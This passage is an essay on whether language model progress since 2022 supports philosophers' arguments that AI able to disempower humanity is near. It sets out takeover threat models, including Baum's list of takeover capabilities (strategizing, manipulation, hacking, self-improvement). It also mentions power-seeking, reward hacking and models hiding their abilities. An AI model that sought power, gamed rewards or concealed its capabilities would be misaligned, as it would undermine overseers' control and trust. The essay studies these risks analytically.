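# Language model progress since 2022 as evidence that agentic AI is near

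## The premise that dangerous AI agents could arrive within decades

Large language models, which are programs that produce text, have been the best-known kind of artificial intelligence (AI) since late 2022. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Some philosophers soon brought these systems into an older debate about whether humanity could lose control of its future to machines it has built.

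A disempowerment argument concludes that it could. Disempowerment is a condition in which humanity can permanently no longer determine its own future, and extinction is one form of it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out such an argument in six claims, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still treats it as a leading version, although he rejects it. Carlsmith's claims concern the years up to 2070:

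1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, and the damage will be very large (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars in all).
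5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The first claim, with its date, is the near-term premise. Each later claim is conditional on the earlier ones, so the conclusion can be no more probable than the near-term premise and can be far less probable. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all the claims are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad challenges the third and fourth claims because he thinks nobody has shown that AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He does not challenge the first claim, though he notes that others dispute it on technical grounds.

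Carlsmith chose 2070 partly for convenience, since he and many of his readers can expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted. A related argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung runs to 2100. Carlsmith adds that his main reasoning doesn't depend on a particular date. But timing affects how much present-day systems can reveal about the dangerous ones, which is why language models are part of the debate.

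The premise is also about AI systems that act as agents. Some writers hold that a catastrophe doesn't require the AI to be an agent, because people could supply the plans and use it as a tool. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could also displace people from the economy, culture and the state until they had no influence left, without any coordinated power-seeking.

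### How developers make a language model

Developers begin with a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They feed it text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text the network receives the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The text itself holds the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The training procedure then adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability, and it repeats this over an enormous body of writing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that this stage maximises:

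$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $D$ is the body of text, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The formula sums the log probabilities that the network gave to the actual tokens and averages the result over the texts.

The text-prediction objective used to train language models has no term for a goal or an action. Carlsmith pointed out that a system trained hard enough on this objective could still develop internal computation that makes and executes plans, because planning is useful for so many things. Its designers might not expect this or be able to tell that it had happened.

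This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. It continues text well but makes a poor assistant because, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), it reproduces the patterns in its training data indiscriminately, including falsehoods and abuse. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses, still using next-token prediction. OpenAI needed only about 13,000 human-written demonstrations for its 2022 model InstructGPT, while developers of later systems often use millions, many of them machine-generated.

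Developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour by rewarding some results over others. In the older form, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers use its scores as the reward for the language model.

The newer form rewards success at tasks that a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that passes its tests. The standard example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, the company first trained a version called R1-Zero from a base model, using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format. R1-Zero learned to reason at length without human examples of reasoning.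 Its text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the full R1 the company alternated this training with worked examples and added preference rewards only near the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls training on checkable outcomes the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from training after the base model and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from making models bigger.

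The remark that a language model "only predicts the next word" is a fair description of how OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 base model, but a poor one of how companies train models in 2026. Newer models still produce one token at a time, but part of their training rewarded the outcome of a whole attempt at a task. This favours whatever internal process leads to the rewarded outcomes. Planning is one such process, and a large stock of learned routines may be another, so knowing how a model was trained is not enough to tell which it uses.

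### Capability, planning and awareness of power

Carlsmith calls the dangerous kind of system an APS system, meaning one that has advanced capabilities, makes plans and is strategically aware.

*Advanced capability* means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, as long as the whole can automate the task more or less fully. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar below human-level ability in every area. He wanted a condition that a threatening system would have to meet, and accepted that some harmless systems would meet it too.

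*Agentic planning* means using models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. For example, a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to choose actions whose outcomes score well by some criteria. Carlsmith allows a machine to use any algorithm, as long as its behaviour is close enough to this kind of planning that an observer could predict it by assuming the machine plans this way. Its objectives don't have to be simple, constant or long-term, and a system that plans only when given a task still counts.

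DeepMind's MuZero meets this standard because it learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses the model to plan its moves. A thermostat does not, even though it reliably brings about a certain temperature, because nothing in it resembles planning with a model of the world. Forest fires and balls rolling downhill fail for the same reason. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith was unsure whether it represents the long-term consequences of its actions and acts in light of them. He was also unsure about systems like GPT-3. He wrote that one can imagine such a model doing something like agentic planning as it generates text, but that the text need not directly reveal whether it does.

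A system can write out a plan without engaging in agentic planning. Suppose someone gives a GPT-3-like system the opening words of an excellent business plan, and the system completes it. However good the plan is, the system did not generate it in order to select outputs, actions or policies that promote its own objectives.

Carlsmith also holds that systems that can only answer questions may count as agents. This is consistent with the test for agency, which concerns how a system arrives at its outputs rather than the range of outputs available to it. A program that can only type replies might choose each one because its model of the reader predicts that the reply will lead to a result the program is built to favour. That program plans and acts, with sentences as its actions. A second program might type the same sentences because they resemble what people usually write in that context, and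 it would not be planning. Telling the two apart requires more than a transcript, for instance a test in which the usual sentence and the effective sentence differ.

A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it uses in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human can. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A language model's training text is full of information about governments, money and computers, and Carlsmith remarks that such training is ill-suited to keeping a system ignorant of its strategic situation. But a language model could answer questions about power correctly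 and still lack strategic awareness if it does not use that knowledge in making plans.

### The estimate for 2070

Carlsmith gave a probability of about 65% that APS systems will become possible and affordable to build before 2070. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but called a figure under 10% "weirdly confident". The estimate is a personal judgement, and he spent less than a page on it. He drew on a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who compared the growth of machine learning with the human brain and estimated a probability of more than 65% for "transformative" AI by the same year. He also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where users gave a median probability of 54% for parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040.

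The third input was a survey of AI researchers, which shows how much such estimates vary with the question asked. Depending on the wording, the median researcher gave a probability of more than 30% or more than 50% that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. When the question was instead about the full automation of labour by the same year, the median was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith advised against putting much weight on any of these figures.

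Forecasts made after ChatGPT's release gave earlier dates. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2023 survey in which researchers gave even odds of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047, and a January 2024 Metaculus forecast of human-level AI in 2032. Definitions differ between surveys, so the dates are not directly comparable. Forecasters in 2023 had also already seen GPT-4 and drawn conclusions from it, so an argument that cites both the model and their forecasts counts part of the same evidence twice.

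### Whether systems plan now, and whether planners are near

In 2021, Carlsmith judged that existing AI systems either did not plan or lacked strategic awareness, but still gave a 65% chance that building systems with both abilities would be feasible by 2070. These judgments are consistent, because whether current systems plan is a separate question from whether their progress makes planning systems likely soon.

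A system that cannot plan may still supply a part that planning systems lacked, such as broad knowledge of the world or the ability to break a goal into steps. Carlsmith describes a company that wants to automate the strategic work of its chief executive. One program predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to further programs. No single program has the goal of raising the company's earnings, but the combination plans in the full sense, with strategic awareness, because its designers put it together to do that. A language model that merely generates plans could serve as the second program. Developers have since used much the same principle to build language agents, which are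 programs that call a language model repeatedly in pursuit of a goal.

An AI system that can plan does not necessarily understand the wider world. AlphaGo planned its moves, but a system that plays board games can improve for decades without learning what a government is.

A machine that writes complex software may not plan, even though people write such software by planning it. Carlsmith thought the record of inferring machine abilities from human ones was "quite poor", because machines have often done a task without the ability that humans use for it. For the same reason, he was unsure how much planning the most useful future systems would need. Bales and colleagues report that the engineer Eric Drexler went further in 2019, arguing that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. Carlsmith replies that planning is a very general way to get things done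 in complex and unfamiliar surroundings, and that many tasks people would pay for have that structure.

### How much an observation should count

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it was more to be expected if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the observation given that the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability given that the hypothesis is false. For a hypothesis $H$ and an observation $E$, Bayes' theorem gives

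$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on the hypothesis after the observation. They equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't change the odds, however impressive it is.

Carlsmith gives a 65% probability, or odds of 65 to 35, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. A new achievement that is twice as probable if they will be feasible by then as if they won't would double those odds, raising the probability to about 79%. A sceptic who started at 10% and applied the same ratio would end at about 18%, so the two would still be far apart on the premise despite agreeing on the strength of the evidence. If the achievement were almost as likely either way, with a ratio of 1.1, Carlsmith's figure would rise only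 to about 67%.

The same observation can be much stronger evidence about current models than about future ones. A careful experiment showing that a leading language model does not plan would be strong evidence about that model, but it might be weak evidence about whether planning systems will exist by 2070, since most people who expect them by then never thought this model planned.

The likelihood ratios of several observations multiply, but each ratio has to take the earlier observations into account. If a single improvement in training made a model better at conversation, examinations and programming, anyone who had seen two of these gains should have expected the third, so the third adds little evidence.

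## How philosophers argue from ChatGPT and GPT-4 to advanced agents

Carlsmith supported his 65% estimate for 2070 mainly with other people's forecasts. After GPT-4 appeared, some philosophers argued for the near-term premise more directly, from what language models could do and how fast they had improved. Dung does this step by step in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (*AI & Society*, 2025; online 2024). Language models matter most to the first of his five premises, that by 2100 humanity will be able to build AI that can permanently disempower humanity.

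As Dung uses the term, an AI system is "capable" of disempowering humanity if it would succeed in an attempt to do so. Humanity is "capable" of building such a system if companies, states and other key actors would produce one given enough effort and too little opposition. Dung's later premises address whether anyone will build the system and whether it will try to disempower humanity.

### Which kinds of AI would be enough

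Dung defines a cognitive capacity as a mental competence that contributes to achieving goals. His examples are memory, planning, reasoning, social cognition and mathematical cognition. He then defines three levels of AI:

- *Powerful AI* is superior to humans, because of its cognitive capacities, in some domains that bring significant power today.
- *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities.
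- *Superintelligence* is vastly superior to humans in all or virtually all of them, by a margin comparable to the one between humans and dogs.

He holds that virtually every superintelligence, a typical AGI and even many kinds of powerful AI could disempower humanity. His main reason is that humans came to dominate other mammals through superior cognition. He adds that electronic signals travel much faster than signals between neurons, and that software doesn't tire and is easy to copy. A company with enough computing power to train such a system could probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies.

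Dung's definition of "powerful AI" follows Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability but omits Carlsmith's other two conditions, planning and strategic awareness. Dung's definition of AGI does include planning, as one of the cognitive capacities in which an AGI outperforms people. So anyone who claims that larger language models will lead to AGI also claims that they will lead to superhuman planning, and needs evidence about planning in particular.

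### The steps from GPT-4 to AGI

The scale of a language model has three components: the number of its weights, the amount of its training text, and the computing power that goes into training it. Dung's case for his first premise runs as follows:

1. Greater scale has improved language models on virtually every interesting test, and has brought abilities that smaller models lacked, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.
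2. Nobody has identified an important capacity that does not improve with scale.
3. GPT-4 seems to be further ahead of GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, than human reasoning is ahead of GPT-4. It would be quite a coincidence if improvement stopped just short of human level.
4. The best-supported hypothesis is therefore that further scaling will bring AGI. Critics who disagree have to say which capacity language models lack and why it is unlikely to emerge with more scale.
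5. Enough computing power for this will be available before 2100. Here Dung relies on Cotra's projections.
6. AGI could probably disempower humanity, so the first premise has a significant probability.

Part of the support for the first step comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's error at predicting text to its scale. They have the form of a power law:

$$L(x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

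Here $L$ is the prediction error, $x$ is model size, amount of text or computing power (as long as the other two are not limiting performance), and $x_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in $x$ divides the error by the same factor, $10^{\alpha}$. The law covers only next-token prediction. Dung accepts that nobody can predict improvements in other capacities this way, so for reasoning or planning he relies on past gains.

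He calls the argument "tentative" and offers a fallback. If scaling language models does not lead to AGI, some other breakthrough might, since 2100 is further away than the founding of AI research in 1956 was when he wrote. How much weight the fallback carries is easy to see in a formula. Let $A$ be the claim that AGI will be feasible by 2100 and $S$ the claim that scaling is enough for it. If $S$ guarantees $A$, as Dung's projections suggest, then

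$$P(A) = P(S) + \left(1 - P(S)\right) \times P(A \mid \text{not-}S)$$

Suppose someone gives $S$ a probability of 30% and thinks that, if $S$ is false, other routes have an even chance of producing AGI by 2100. That person should put AGI by 2100 at 65%. If a critic persuades them to lower $S$ to 5%, the total falls only to about 53%, because most of their confidence came from the long period ahead rather than from language models. Carlsmith's date of 2070 leaves less time for unknown breakthroughs, so the evidence from language models matters more to a forecast for that year.

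Dung also concedes that a nuclear war or similar disruption could halt technological progress and tells readers to lower their confidence in the premise accordingly.

### Improvement without a known exception

No one has found an important capacity that scale does not improve, but this is evidence that none exists only to the extent that researchers would have found one. Suppose they had a 90% chance of discovering any such capacity by 2024. Finding none would then be ten times as likely if none existed as if one did, which is strong evidence. If their chance was 50%, it would be only twice as likely. The higher figure is reasonable for school subjects, because tests are cheap and plentiful. Testing whether a system can carry out a plan over months, against people who resist it, is slow and expensive, so a lasting weakness there could more easily have escaped notice.

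A capacity can also improve with every increase in scale and still never reach human level. Take the function

$$C(s) = C_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

where $s$ is scale, starting at 1. The capacity $C$ grows whenever $s$ grows but always stays below $C_{\max}$. If $C_{\max}$ lies below human level, scale will never close the gap, even though every experiment will confirm that the capacity improves with scale. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, sketches a curve that rises and then flattens for the risk from successively larger models. He drew it by hand to show how little anyone knows about its shape or where it would level off.

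Critics had also named a candidate for the missing capacity, which was planning, the one that matters most for agents. Dung cites a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues as evidence that language models can reason across domains, while Baum cites it as evidence that GPT-4 was bad at planning. In one test, the researchers asked the model for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does, and suggested using the pattern noun, verb, noun. GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". The task is hard for a system that starts a sentence without having worked out how it will end. The result does not refute Dung, because a weak ability can still improve with scale.

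Forecasts that progress would stop have a poor record too. Bales and colleagues cite three works that predict, on empirical grounds, that growth in AI capabilities will level off. Two of them, by Modis and by Plebe and Perconti, date from 2012, just before a decade of rapid progress in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The third, by Thorstad, dates from 2022.

Progress has continued since Dung wrote, but it has shifted towards later training and extra computation, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Whether this supports him depends on what "scaling" covers. In a footnote he says he assumes only that AGI needs no foundational conceptual breakthrough, not that the same algorithms will be enough. On that reading, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a moderate adjustment, and the recent gains fit his hypothesis. But they fit almost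 as well with the view that bigger models alone would never have been enough and developers had to add something. The gains are good evidence that AI is still advancing, but they do little to show which view is right.

### Measuring the distance to human level

Dung's claim that GPT-4 had already covered most of the distance to human reasoning is an impression based on real-world usefulness and test results. Comparing distances requires a scale that measures how far apart levels of reasoning are, not just which is higher. Bales and colleagues make a related point about theories of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors. These theories often assume that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If levels of intelligence can only be ranked, it makes no sense to say that one is twice another,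 so the assumption has no clear meaning.

Subtracting scores has the same problem. Suppose one scale puts GPT-1 at 1, GPT-4 at 8 and a human at 10. GPT-4 is then 7 points above GPT-1 and only 2 below the human. Replacing every score $x$ with $2^x$ keeps the ranking but changes the scores to 2, 256 and 1,024. GPT-4 is now 254 points above GPT-1 and 768 below the human, so most of the distance from GPT-1 to the human remains. Choosing between the scales requires a measure with a meaningful unit, such as the money or working time that a system saves.

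A single score also doesn't show how uneven a system's abilities are. A model that exceeds most people in general knowledge but is far below human level at long-term planning may still have an average close to human level, even though a takeover depends on long-term planning.

The coincidence argument also assumes that whatever limits scaling has nothing to do with human beings. If the limit could fall anywhere in a wide range, it would be surprising for it to fall in a narrow band just below human level. But language models learn from human writing, and a system that learns by imitation might well level off around the quality of what it imitates. Dung raises this objection himself and replies that language models process information faster than people and can hold more in working memory, so they could learn superhuman reasoning from human data. He adds that developers increasingly train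 them on images and other material too.

Greater speed and memory would let a model apply human-quality reasoning to far more material, but that doesn't mean the reasoning itself can become better than its sources. Stronger support for Dung's answer came in 2025 from DeepSeek's R1-Zero. It learned to reason through reward-based training, a method Dung did not discuss, so human examples need not set the limit on problems with checkable answers. Answers in military and political strategy can't be checked as quickly, so a ceiling near human level is still plausible there.

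A shortage of text could also have halted progress, for reasons unrelated to human ability. Baum reports a 2022 projection that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. He adds that models might generate training data themselves, with uncertain effects on their abilities.

### Who has to prove what

Dung lists many things that critics have suggested language models might lack: generality, compositional representation (building complex thoughts out of reusable parts), causal and symbolic models of the world, perception and a body, and the ability to learn from little data. He replies that current models typically already have versions of these capacities. He cites experiments for some of them and calls the evidence for causal understanding preliminary. He concludes that the burden of proof is on the critics.

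The reply answers the claim that language models have none of these capacities, but AGI in Dung's sense has to exceed humans in virtually all of them, which takes much more than having a version of each. A chess beginner has a version of a grandmaster's skill, but that doesn't mean the beginner will become a grandmaster.

Dung also demands that critics explain why a missing capacity is unlikely to emerge. But by his own account, nobody can predict from scaling laws how capacities other than text prediction will improve. If so, critics can't meet this demand, and Dung can't show that planning will emerge either. That uncertainty supports a middling probability for AGI through scaling, rather than treating AGI as the default until someone proves otherwise.

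One reader objected, in an online discussion of Dung's paper, that neither theory nor experience gives us reason to believe we know how to build machines that surpass humans in planning, reasoning and general executive ability. But Dung's first premise concerns what people will know how to do by 2100, and few inventions were understood 75 years ahead. The reader also overlooked game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which had already planned better than any human within the rules of one game. The objection is much stronger against the claim that language models have put general planners within reach, because a planner for one board game is poor evidence for that claim.

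Much popular criticism of AI risk does not address the first premise. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three arguments from newspapers, blogs and social media, which they call the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to the Distraction Argument, talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Even if this is entirely correct, AI capable of disempowering humanity could still be feasible by 2100.

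Swoboda and colleagues also dispute the claim that talk of existential risk drove the hype and investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted interest and money, and the faster development that followed raised concern. If they are right, the number of people who became worried after 2022 adds little to the evidence, since many of them were responding to the same product.

### A plateau lasting decades or millennia

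Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), also shift the burden of proof, but they do it by asking sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. They sort the possible answers into four "survival stories". In the first, technical plateau, AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity because the science is too difficult. In the others, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

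To expect a technical plateau is to deny Dung's first premise over a much longer period. The three philosophers offer one reason to expect it, taken from earlier work by David Chalmers: intelligence may not be a single quantity, so learning, reasoning, language and creativity might each improve without adding up to a general intelligence greater than ours. The philosophers respond that the danger doesn't require superintelligence, because millions of human-level systems controlling weapons and much of the economy could be enough.

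Cappelen and colleagues argue much as Dung does that such systems are coming. Scaling laws predicted many of the impressive results of language models, and larger models tend to develop new capabilities. Cappelen and colleagues also say explicitly, as Dung's main text does not, that much more computing power might give language models more agential abilities, including models of the world and long-term planning. They acknowledge that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, thinks planning cannot come from scaling. They also mention the worry that developers will run out of human text and that models will learn badly from text that other models wrote.

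Cappelen and colleagues respond that these difficulties may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. That is reasonable for their purposes, since they ask whether humanity will survive for thousands of years. But they thereby concede the main point against the near-term premise, which is about the next few decades. If planning needs a new design that takes researchers 150 years to find, there is no technical plateau over millennia, but Carlsmith's claim about 2070 and Dung's about 2100 are still false. Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges could also apply to shorter periods, but they do not answer these two difficulties for such periods.

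The effect on their overall estimate is easy to calculate. They multiply the probabilities that each survival story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the probability of destruction is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 6.25\%$$

If progress in language models persuades someone that a technical plateau has only a 10% chance, and the other figures stay the same, the first factor rises to 0.9 and the result to 11.25%. Even very strong evidence against a plateau can at most double the original figure, to 12.5%, because the other three stories remain just as likely.

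In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply to the paper, Sterri and Skjelbred consider a possible ban and suggest that the most effective path to survival may be through workers' movements. Their proposal assumes that the technology would otherwise succeed, so it does not help answer the technical question of whether it will.

### Agency in Dung's footnote

In a footnote, Dung gives two answers to the objection that only an agent could disempower humanity and that current AI systems are not agents.

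The first answer is that current systems differ from full agents only in degree. His evidence is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want. He argues that a sufficiently powerful system that behaved like this could plausibly disempower humanity, so the agency needed to do so might emerge as other abilities grow, particularly long-term planning and reasoning. The second answer is that developers have incentives to build agents deliberately, and he points to language agents as an example.

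Reward hacking is weak evidence of planning. Bales and colleagues describe a program meant to win a boat race in a video game. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles that kept earning points instead of finishing the race. A program could do this by planning, using a model of the game to work out which route would score best. It could equally do so out of habit, because training strengthened whatever movements had earned points before. Either can be harmful, but a habit would not let a system prepare for opposition it had never met, as a takeover would require.

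The first answer also assumes part of what it needs to show. On this answer, agency grows out of long-term planning, which sceptics think language models lack. Dung's evidence for growth in planning is the general record of scaling, which is weakest for abilities that researchers can't easily test.

Dung's argument depends on agency even before the later premise that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. His first premise concerns systems that would succeed if they tried, and it is unclear what would make that true of a system that can't try to do anything. For example, a library contains the knowledge to build many weapons, but it can't try to win a war, so it is unclear what it would mean to say that it would win if it tried. When Dung argues that AI will try, he assumes that it strongly optimises for some goal. He suggests that the reward in reinforcement learning determines that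 goal, and acknowledges significant uncertainty about how advanced systems will work inside.

His second answer is better because it doesn't assume that planning will emerge without developers trying to build it. If agents are profitable, companies will try to build them. But a motive to build something does not show that the attempt will succeed by a given date. People had strong motives to build flying machines for centuries before they could. Evidence for this answer would have to come from how well the agents that developers build perform.

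### Goals by design or through training

Bales and colleagues also start from present abilities, citing AI systems that beat the best humans at strategy games, score highly on standardised tests, help design drugs, write code and converse well. They expect rapid progress as competition grows and hardware and algorithms improve. They rely on expert surveys and forecasts for the date of human-level AI, rather than inferring its arrival from the trend in language models as Dung does.

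They do discuss in the main text the assumption that future AI will have goals, and say that it may deserve further scrutiny. They describe two routes to such goals, both taken from Carlsmith. Designers may deliberately build AI to pursue goals, as the makers of the early agent Auto-GPT tried to do, or goal pursuit may emerge unintentionally in training. They set Drexler's case for advanced AI without goals against both routes.

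An agent that works well after a developer adds memory and tools to a language model is direct evidence for the design route. If customers prefer it to simpler tools, it also counts against Drexler's claim that such agents are unnecessary. It provides little evidence about emergence, because the developer supplied the goal and the loop that pursues it. Evidence for emergence would have to show a model pursuing a goal that neither its designers nor its users gave it, in a way that isn't explained by copying text about goals.

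Bales and colleagues also describe a more abstract argument for expecting AI systems to have goals. According to this argument, a system will be open to manipulation unless it behaves as an expected utility maximiser, which always picks the action with the best average outcome by some consistent measure of value. Advanced systems would presumably avoid manipulation, so they would behave like agents with goals. Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have each objected that the connection between avoiding manipulation and maximising utility is less simple than this. The argument doesn't depend on language models, so a reader who accepts it would have expected advanced agents even before ChatGPT was released.

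Bales and colleagues also report Chalmers's argument that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, then nothing in principle prevents people from producing it artificially. This supports the possibility of such machines but not any particular date, since evolution took a very long time. Evidence about timing has to come from recent progress in deep learning. Bales and colleagues conclude that the main questions are unsettled, and they ask readers to judge whether the arguments make their conclusions plausible rather than whether they prove them.

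### Language models and the demands of a takeover

Baum approaches the question from the other end. He collected from earlier literature the characteristics that an AI system might need to take over the world, and compared them with what researchers had observed in language models. He summarises the risk from a given system as

$$R = P_T(C_1, \ldots, C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

$P_T$ is the probability that the system can take over, and depends on six capabilities. $P_K$ is the probability that a system with that ability would cause a catastrophe, and depends on whether it has dangerous goals. $P_T$ therefore closely resembles Dung's first premise, but applies to one system at a time. Baum warns that the characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

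| Capability | What a takeover might need | What Baum reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | The system keeps raising its own abilities | Models improved at mathematics and coding with data they had generated, but industrial research drove most progress |
| Strategizing | Plans for distant goals in the face of intelligent opposition | Poor results on basic planning tasks |
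| Social manipulation | People help the system, knowingly or not | Some success at deception, mostly in games and controlled tests |
| Hacking | The system breaks into computers in pursuit of its own goals | Useful tools for human hackers and defenders |
| Technology research | The system leads the development of new technology | Useful tools for chemists, with a tendency to invent facts |
| Economic productivity | The system earns resources or makes human workers unnecessary | Gains for workers, especially less skilled ones, but large losses for the developers |

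Baum calls strategizing arguably the most important of these capabilities and finds it hard to imagine a takeover without it. Language models also fell short most clearly in this area. He concludes that the models of the time had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. He does not put the probability at zero, because the models might have undiscovered abilities, a takeover might require less capability than the literature suggests, or a model might be hiding what it could do.

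These findings describe models from 2023 and early 2024. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to train models to complete whole tasks, so the entries on planning, hacking and research can't be relied on to describe models in 2026. The comparison is still useful because it requires separate evidence for each capability. Better conversation would raise the entry for social manipulation but not the one for strategizing, whereas Dung treats both capabilities as support for a general trend.

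Baum found experts divided over whether deep learning can produce every type of intelligence. He thought future language models would probably pose a low risk because deep learning seems to have fundamental limits. He was somewhat uncertain, because language models had surprised researchers before and nobody fully understands how they work inside, so he gave some weight to the possibility that those who believe in scaling are correct.

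Baum also considered systems in which a language model is only one component. In 2022, researchers at Meta combined a language model with planning algorithms to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray each other. The language model handled the conversation, and other software helped choose the moves. He suggested that language models might contribute to takeover risk mainly in this way, with a different kind of AI supplying the strategy. If so, the near-term premise depends on how soon developers can build a general planner. The Diplomacy program's planner worked only for that game.

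## What fluent conversation shows about planning

Meta's Diplomacy program used a language model to talk and other software to choose moves. GPT-4 had no separate planner, so researchers had to use its written output to judge whether it could plan. The best-known attempt is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model.

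The researchers invented their own tasks because GPT-4 might have seen the questions from standard tests in its training text. They read its answers and asked follow-up questions, a method they acknowledged to be subjective and informal. At their request, GPT-4 wrote a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It also drew a crude but recognisable unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. When they deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to restore it, it put the new horn in the right place. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three rows of three on the book and resting the laptop on them. It also did well on programming questions like those in job interviews, and on stories in which a character believes something false.

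Bubeck and colleagues were most impressed by the breadth of these abilities and by how freely GPT-4 combined them. They defined AGI as a system with broad abilities at or above human level, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and concluded that GPT-4 was an early, incomplete form of it.

Their results on planning fit that definition poorly. GPT-4 failed a five-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves discs between three rods without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. It miscounted the primes between 150 and 250, but found all 18 when the researchers told it to list them. It did much better on short calculations when it wrote out the intermediate steps.

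Bubeck and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing incremental tasks from discontinuous ones. A writer can finish an incremental task, such as a summary, by adding one sentence after another. A discontinuous task, such as a riddle or a new proof, needs an idea about the whole answer before the writing starts. They thought GPT-4 was weak at discontinuous tasks because it produced one token at a time and had nowhere to draft and revise.

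That explanation is plausible for GPT-4 but doesn't show that every language model must fail this way. People also speak one word at a time, and a network could in principle work out an ending internally before it produces the first word. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them the room to draft that GPT-4 lacked.

The informal method limits what the results can show. The researchers chose which conversations to print, and outsiders could not repeat them on the same version of the model. A printed success shows that GPT-4 could do a task at least once, but not how often it would succeed. Still, the paper documents a model that talked fluently about almost anything and failed at a five-move puzzle, which is a good reason not to infer the ability to plan from fluent conversation.

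### Command of language and the thinking behind it

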